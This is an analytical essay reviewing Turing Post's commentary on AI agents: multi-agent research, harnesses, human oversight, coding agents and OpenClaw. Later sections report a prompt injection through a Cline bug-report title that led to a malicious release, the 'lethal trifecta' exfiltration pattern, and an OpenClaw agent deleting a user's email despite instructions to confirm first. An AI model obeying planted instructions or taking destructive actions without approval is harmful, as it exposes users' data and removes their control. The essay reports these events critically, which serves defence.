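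A later Turing Post episode, *Why Single AI Isn't Enough?*, traces the idea to the 1970s and 1980s. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, a manager agent announced a task, other agents bid for it, and the manager chose the best bid. The episode acknowledges that coordination is hard. Se sounded more confident in *9 Recent advances in Multi-Agent Systems (all open-source)*, a Hugging Face post of November 2025, which describes splitting tasks across agents as "now seen as one of the most effective ways to build an AI stack".

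Within weeks, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) reported much more mixed results in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared one agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

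Their results support the third episode's warning about errors. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their output before combining it, errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2. A central coordinator cut this to 4.4, which favours designs like the questionnaire system, which has a manager and a checker. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent scored above about 45%. That threshold is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explained little more than a third of the variation in performance.

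In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a single agent and six multi-agent designs, including AutoGen, on 3,302 problems from ten tests. They used GPT-4.1 throughout, repeated the experiment three times, and counted the tokens used, which are the units of text that models read and write. They also ran each design once on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web, inspecting files and using tools.

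| Design | Accuracy on ten tests | Tokens relative to one agent | Accuracy on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 1.00 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | 37.0% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | 35.8% |

The token column covers only the ten tests. AutoGen came last in both comparisons, although it used about half as many tokens as the single agent on the ten tests. Fu and colleagues rebuilt each design on a common platform, and nobody tested the questionnaire system itself. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that AutoGen's approach "ensures" better answers.

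More discussion can also make an answer worse. Across 371 problems in one ChatEval run on school mathematics, the group corrected six of the first agent's wrong answers but changed 36 of its right answers to wrong ones. ChatEval did better on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where it scored 85.3% and the single agent scored 63.1%.

Jarvis is the best evidence for Turing Post's side. It plans a task, assigns the parts to executors and combines the results. On GAIA, it solved 15 more tasks than the single agent and used about 28% fewer tokens. This was a single run, so the exact lead may not hold. But GAIA is closer to the work people want agents to do than school mathematics problems are.

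Some of the reported gains from multi-agent systems may come from extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same budget of "thinking" tokens on questions that require several facts. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless it had trouble using its context, the text it has to read at each step. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains why either approach can do better. An agent that hands over a summary loses some information, but the next agent starts with a shorter context that is easier to use. Splitting the work helps when, over the whole job, the benefit of shorter contexts outweighs the loss of information.

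For the questionnaire system, this suggests using separate agents for unrelated groups of questions, especially if the source documents are long. A checker is worth having if it compares the answer with those documents rather than just rereading it. An ordinary function can check that a link opens, without a model.

### The software around the model

FOD#136, from around January 20, 2026, is also about long jobs. In that issue, Turing Post's *The Agent Stack Is Becoming Real Software* argues that "what breaks first in real agent deployments is not at all intelligence" but endurance, and objects to two years of treating the story of agents as one about reasoning. Over hours or days, agents repeat work, lose track of what they were doing and fill their context with records of old steps.

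The issue bases its argument on the previous week's papers. ML-Master 2.0 separates passing details from lessons worth keeping. MemoBrain removes failed steps from an agent's memory and condenses finished ones. A third paper lets agents write and check new tools while they work. Turing Post concludes that agent failures increasingly resemble software faults such as a "memory leak", and that the most valuable practitioners will be those who can diagnose whole systems.

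The diagnosis is plausible, but a week of research papers can't show what fails first in real deployments. Several of the papers are about training models to reason more efficiently, which doesn't fit the thesis well. A model that makes fewer mistakes also has fewer dead ends to store in memory.

The software around the model is commonly called a "harness". *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) defines it as what controls the model's inputs, its interactions with tools and the state of the work. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) define it more narrowly, as the code that determines what to store, retrieve and show to the model. They also built a system to improve harnesses automatically. A coding agent reads the code, scores and full logs of earlier harnesses, works out why they failed and writes new ones. The system tests these and saves the results for the next round. A typical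 run tries about 60 harnesses, all with the same model.

On three text-classification tasks, the best harness averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the strongest hand-designed one, and gave the model less than a quarter as much extra text to read. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. Accuracy on a chemistry task fell from 16% to 14%. In a separate comparison, the best harness scored 56.7% when the coding agent could read the full logs and 41.3% when the agent saw only code and scores.

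In an April 2026 digest, Turing Post said the paper showed that better orchestration "can outperform hand-designed agent pipelines". This summary is fair, and the paper supports FOD#136's view that the software around the model deserves attention. The paper also shows how much that software depends on better models, because Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026.

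Harnesses also matter commercially. The same digest reported that Anthropic would charge separately when subscribers used Claude through outside harnesses such as OpenClaw. Turing Post wondered whether the reason was computing costs or control of "the agent layer".

### The place of people

Turing Post's *Humans as Tools?*, the fifteenth episode, defines "human in the loop" as designing a system so that people check its output, steer it or override it. One example is a workflow that waits for a person's approval before acting. The writer, who regularly uses a self-driving car, wants to stay in the loop but finds it annoying when the car requires attention every few minutes.

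The episode's most interesting idea is the "human as a tool", in which a person is one more function the model can call. The model writes a question, the software sends it to the person, and the reply comes back like any other result. The model decides when to involve the person, whereas with an approval step the program does, for example by blocking a payment until someone agrees. For risky actions, only the approval step offers real protection, because a model that has to recognise when it needs help may be confident and make a bad payment without consulting anyone.

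Willison (2026) quoted the software writer Jon Udell, who dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because it "cedes authority to the machines". Udell prefers to think of the loop as belonging to people, who invite agents into it.

"Co-agency" is closer to Udell's view. The next episode, Turing Post's *Co-Agency as The Ultimate Extension of Human*, uses the term for people and AI working as partners and achieving what neither could alone. It begins with Doug Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of interactive computing, which he meant to extend human abilities rather than replace them. The writer also usually checks whether ChatGPT knows a subject, such as child psychology, before giving it a task. This may help by putting the subject into the conversation, but ChatGPT answering "yes" is poor evidence that it knows enough.

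The fifth episode had already reviewed a study of such partnerships, *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication*, by Wang and Goel of Georgia Tech. Theory of mind is the human ability to work out what others think and want. In the study's framework, a person and an AI system each build a picture of the other, recognise how the other sees them, and revise both pictures as they communicate. According to Turing Post, the researchers studied AI teaching assistants in online courses and people's reactions when an AI misjudged their personal traits. The review draws a lesson about trust and clear communication but reports no figures, so readers can't tell how much the framework helped.

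By 2026 the newsletter's focus had moved from one person and one model to whole organisations. In The Org Age of AI, Schenk and Se examine what changes when AI becomes, in Turing Post's words, "an operational resource". The series covers returns on investment, redesigned workflows and companies built around AI from the start, with one instalment on teams of one to ten people. According to Turing Post's profile of Schenk, the series also examines how agents change the shape of teams and the unit of work.

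The revised thirteenth episode connects this with tool calls. For startups, Turing Post writes, "tools and workflows must be structured and machine-readable from day one". An experienced employee may know from habit which invoices need a second look, but someone has to write that rule down for an agent and, if the invoices are large, should also put it into the code that approves payments.

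## Which agent claims Turing Post calls hype and which it calls real

Turing Post's weekly digest is more opinionated than its series on agents. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Se, Schenk and their guests judged many of the biggest claims about agents, and enough evidence has since emerged to check those judgments.

| Date and author | Claim | Verdict at the time | How the verdict looks in late 2026 |
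|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Turing Post | AI is taking over coding | Real | Right, though people still have to check the code |
| June 2025, builders Se interviewed | Agents can work reliably without supervision | Not yet | Out of date for much coding, still right about security |
| June 2025, Schenk | A long run shows that an agent is good | Hype | Right when two agents do the same task |
| June and December 2025, Se | 2025 is the year of agents | Hype | Right for most office work, too harsh on coding |
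| December 2025, Se | Checking AI becomes a core skill | Real | Well supported in coding and mathematics |
| April 2026, Se | OpenClaw's readable files make agents easier to understand | Real | Partly right, but silent on security |

### "It's NOT the year of agents"

Se (2025) gave that headline to FOD#107, the June 30 issue of *Froth on the Daydream*, which shares a byline with Schenk. The headline also called 2025 the year people got used to AI instead. Expectations had been high. In January, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had written that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year.

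Se returned to the line in Turing Post's *FOD#132*, in late December 2025, and said it felt "even truer now". She drew a comparison with the internet, where people once noticed the screech of a dial-up modem and now just check the Wi-Fi speed. This claim about habits is hard to test. She was more concrete in O'Reilly's *The Year in AI with Ksenia Se*, a podcast interview from the end of the year. She said companies couldn't simply take agents and have them work, because they first had to build workflows and infrastructure around them. Her host, Ben Lorica, saw many pilot projects but less large-scale automation than he had expected. He considered coding an exception, partly because customers don't deal with the results directly.

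Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had taken a similar view in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published on January 1, 2025. He forecast that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. Later that month, he gave his reasons: agents need common sense and sound reasoning, and nobody had a principled way to stop models from making things up. He still expected agents to be worth trillions eventually, but probably not this decade outside narrow uses.

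Both were largely right about office work in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. He also points out that no kind of work other than programming got an equivalent of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Programming was different. In June 2025, the month of Se's headline, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) said he now used Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off", which he wouldn't have believed six months earlier. That October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called agents "slop" and thought their problems would take about a decade to work through. Willison agreed that agents able to replace a person weren't arriving in 2025, but said that good coding agents "are here already". Two months later, Wiblin recounts, Karpathy was calling agents "alien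 tools" that were "rocking the profession".

So Se's headline fits most jobs, but not those of her most technical readers, and it doesn't quite fit her own. Early in 2025, Turing Post introduced OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, as its "newest hire" at $200 a month. It replaced nobody at the newsletter, but Se called it a "game-changer" that had significantly cut the hours spent on research. Marcus's forecast for 2025 has held up better than his forecast for the decade, since programming is hardly a narrow use.

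In *Use Agents or Be Left Behind*, Dettmers (2026) separates hype from reality by type of claim rather than by year. Tim Dettmers is a professor who had used Claude Code for eight months, mostly for writing. He considers it hype to run many agents in parallel, to expect programmers' productivity gains in every job, or to leave agents entirely alone. Software has many independent bugs and features that agents can work on at once, but most work doesn't divide that way. He also thinks agents should write more than 90% of code and text, which is advice, not a measurement.

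His email example shows how both can be true. If reading a message takes a minute and answering it takes 30 seconds, a drafting agent can save at most 30 seconds. The user still has to read the message, and now has to read and correct the draft too. If checking the draft takes 30 seconds, the agent saves no time. A long grant proposal is better suited to an agent, because writing it takes far longer than reading it.

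### "Long runs aren't impressive"

Schenk made this judgment in a guide to coding agents in Turing Post's *FOD#106*, on June 23, 2025. He was unimpressed by a boast that Claude had spent seven hours reorganising a codebase. On one task, Google's agent Jules had taken 6 minutes and GitHub's Copilot agent had taken 30, but Copilot's result "was not 5 times better". Schenk took this to mean that Copilot was "5x stupider", and added that 30 seconds would have been better still.

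He is right that if two agents do the same task equally well, the faster one is better. But one task isn't enough to rank two products, and an agent can be slow for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as waiting for tests to run. The seven-hour boast was also about a different job, and there was no faster run of that job to compare it with. Running time depends on the size of the job, the speed of the model and the number of agents sharing the work. The time a skilled person would need is a better guide to difficulty. An agent that does a person's day of work in 30 minutes has done more than one that does a person's hour of work in 6 minutes.

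Results from newer models support Schenk's basic point. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 and scored 65.7%, while GPT-6 Astra needed only about 40 minutes and scored 72.6%.

A much longer run in 2026 is a harder test of his judgment. In September, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of Claude agents had worked on it for about eleven days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, held a five-year grant for the same task, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The run is impressive because it was so short compared with the grant. Buzzard thinks we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

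The run also consisted of many small jobs. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the coordination software, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean. The run averaged one theorem every 32 seconds, close to Schenk's ideal of half a minute, but only because many agents worked at once. The software, Prove2Me, kept a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, so agents could work on separate branches and reuse finished results. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports a total output of about six billion tokens.

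Counting agents is no more informative than counting days. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Mann's remark that "11 AI agents" means about as much as "11 spreadsheets".

Schenk was too quick to dismiss staying on task, though. He called it "cool from a technical perspective" and moved on, but seven months later Turing Post named endurance as the first thing to fail in real use. The Fermat run was valuable because it combined endurance with a reliable check. Lean verified the finished proof, which at 13 million lines was too long for anyone to read, and a separate program confirmed that it proved the right theorem.

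### Coding as the first real use

Turing Post had called AI coding real before either of those June headlines. In FOD#98, from April 2025, it wrote that coding was "turning into an AI-first economic function". It cited Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 coding interactions, which classified 79% of Claude Code interactions as "automation", compared with 49% in the ordinary Claude chat service.

These figures describe how people used Claude, and "automation" means that the model carried out a task instead of helping a person do it. They don't show that AI had automated 79% of programming. Turing Post acknowledged that the users were early adopters, and developers were still checking the output. Turing Post also suggested that simple interface jobs "might be the first to collapse", but a count of conversations can't establish that.

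The broader judgment has held up well. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Willison (2026) places an "inflection point" for coding agents in November 2025. In September 2026, after a trial that used more than 20 billion tokens, Latent Space described GPT-6 Astra as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

FOD#98 also separated "vibe coding" from engineering. Karpathy had coined the term two months earlier for quick, disposable projects where the user accepts every suggestion without reading the code. Turing Post counted anyone who reviews, tests, understands and can explain the code as engineering, whether or not AI wrote it. That rule has become harder to follow as agents write more of the code. Willison's highlights include the observation that "the bottleneck has moved to testing".

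In his guide in FOD#106, Schenk advises returning to an earlier checkpoint, a saved version that worked, when an agent goes wrong, and adding context to the request instead of typing in capital letters. He also recommends keeping the team's preferred methods in a rules file beside the code, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads, so that each new session starts with the same instructions. For small experiments, he would skip the elaborate structure that some agents add, because a future agent can tidy up.

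His most debatable claim is about technical debt, the extra work that today's shortcuts will cause later. He argues that old debt shrinks if agents make that work easier: "Yesterday's code suddenly got way better!" This is true of a fixed amount of old code. But if agents repair code five times faster and also produce five times as much of it, with as many shortcuts per line, the total repair time stays the same. Human review also doesn't speed up just because writing does.

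Agents may make a program easy to rewrite, but somebody also has to maintain the rewrite. In November 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, on rewrites of curl in the language Rust. Stenberg said his team had since made a little over 200 bug fixes that none of the rewrites had, and expected to make about 200 more within a month.

### What builders still doubted

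Turing Post's *FOD#104* (June 10, 2025) summarizes Se's interviews at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco with Willison, swyx of Latent Space, Jerry Liu of LlamaIndex and Docker founder Solomon Hykes, among others. The opinions are theirs, and they disagreed. Some already used agents for most of their coding, while others thought coding agents made too many mistakes and needed "babysitting". A few expected that to change by the end of the year, which turned out to be a good forecast.

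The summary also reports scepticism about fully autonomous agents and about agents that talk to each other. Part of this rests on a mistake about MCP, which the summary expands as "multi-agent conversation and planning" and says most people hadn't put into production. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, so the remark was probably about connecting models to tools and is weak evidence about teams of agents.

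The interviewees were most clearly right about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They called it unsolved after two and a half years and described models as "fundamentally gullible". In January 2026, an attacker put such an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, a coding assistant, and a Claude session that sorted the reports read it. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline release, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

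### Verification and the 95% target

FOD#132 mixes Se's views with predictions from nine other people, and readers could easily credit her with theirs. Shanea Leven, who runs Empromptu, predicted that businesses would demand "95%+ reliability" and, incorrectly, that the chat box would die in 2026. Ollie Carmichael of Adarga expected defence, finance and healthcare to lose patience with systems that can't guarantee precision. Christopher Wendling of IntelliTrade predicted a turn away from backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. He offered the logic function XOR as proof of its limits, an odd choice because small networks trained by backpropagation were learning XOR in the 1980s.

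In her own conclusion, under the heading "Verification Over Belief", Se writes that knowing how to "check outputs, constrain systems, and detect failure" becomes a core skill. She adds that the future belongs to "Operators", a word she borrows from Leven, by which she means people who decide where AI belongs and how it may act.

Leven doesn't specify whether her 95% applies to each step or to the whole job, and the difference is large because errors compound, as in Huyen's calculation. Suppose a job has 20 steps, every step must be right, and errors are independent. With 95% reliability per step, the chance of finishing correctly is

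0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

To finish correctly 95% of the time, the agent needs a per-step reliability of

0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.997, or 99.7%.

That means about one error in 390 steps instead of one in 20. Even 95% for the whole job may be too low, because a company that processes 1,000 invoices a month would still get 50 wrong.

The same arithmetic makes a good case for Se's conclusion. Suppose a checker examines each step, never rejects a correct one and misses a share *m* of the errors, and the agent repeats any rejected step until one passes. If *p* is the agent's reliability on a single attempt, the reliability of an accepted step is

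*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*).

With *p* at 95% and a checker that misses one error in 20, each accepted step is right about 99.7% of the time, so the whole job comes out right about 95% of the time, even though the agent itself hasn't improved. With a checker that misses half the errors, the job comes out right only 59% of the time. These figures are optimistic because real checkers also reject some good work, and an agent may repeat the same mistake.

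Agents still needed such help in 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, well short of 95%. How hard an agent's work is to check depends on the task. Lean checks proofs mechanically, but checking a research report takes someone who knows the subject well enough to notice that the main finding is missing, so the skill Se describes is much harder to acquire there.

### OpenClaw's soul, memory and dreams

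In FOD#147, from early April 2026, Se praised the way OpenClaw's developers talk about their assistant. She was responding to an essay by Dave Morin of the OpenClaw Foundation about three text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's identity, MEMORY.md holds what it keeps from experience, and DREAMS.md is for combining recent experience with older memories.

"Dreaming" is an optional background process that sorts recent information, moves whatever seems lasting into long-term memory and can write a diary of what it did. If a user mentions several times that she takes no calls before ten, dreaming might turn this into a permanent note. She could then open the file and correct or delete the note.

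Se argues that the metaphor does "real interface work" because it describes machine maintenance in words anyone can grasp. The words lead to files that users can inspect and edit, so she thinks they replace "speculation with inspectability". She insists that "soul" and "dream" don't imply sentience, and says the plain technical documentation proves it. In the same editorial she discusses an Anthropic paper on representations of emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations influence the model's behaviour, but she stresses that Anthropic does not claim the model feels anything.

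Se's argument works as a defence of clear design. The documentation shows that OpenClaw's makers aren't claiming sentience, which is enough to answer readers who take the names literally. It can't settle whether any AI system has experiences. Inspecting the files also has limits, because they contain what OpenClaw has stored, and the model may still fail to use that information or interpret it incorrectly.

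In February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on March 8 that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. According to Willison's notes on the case, the instruction was lost during compaction, in which the software shortens earlier text to make room for more. A program that blocked deletions until Yue approved them would have prevented this. A readable memory file would not have, though it might have helped her work out afterwards what had happened.

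Readable files can also help an intruder. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Through a badly configured page, an outsider could read the agent's passwords, keys and months of private messages, and could alter what the owner saw. The ability to alter what the owner sees directly undermines Se's case, because inspection is useful only if the owner sees the real contents.

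Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the wider danger that an agent can leak data if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out. An attacker can put instructions in that content telling the agent to send the data out. OpenClaw has all three abilities once a user connects it to email. Turing Post had already covered the trifecta in a December 2025 interview.

FOD#147 came out a month after the Krebs report but doesn't mention security, lost instructions or exposed control pages. Se's subject was language, so she didn't owe readers a full security review. But she told them that OpenClaw "serves people because it's a clever system organized by humans". Its friendly vocabulary may lead some of them to give it access to an inbox before setting any limits on what it can delete.
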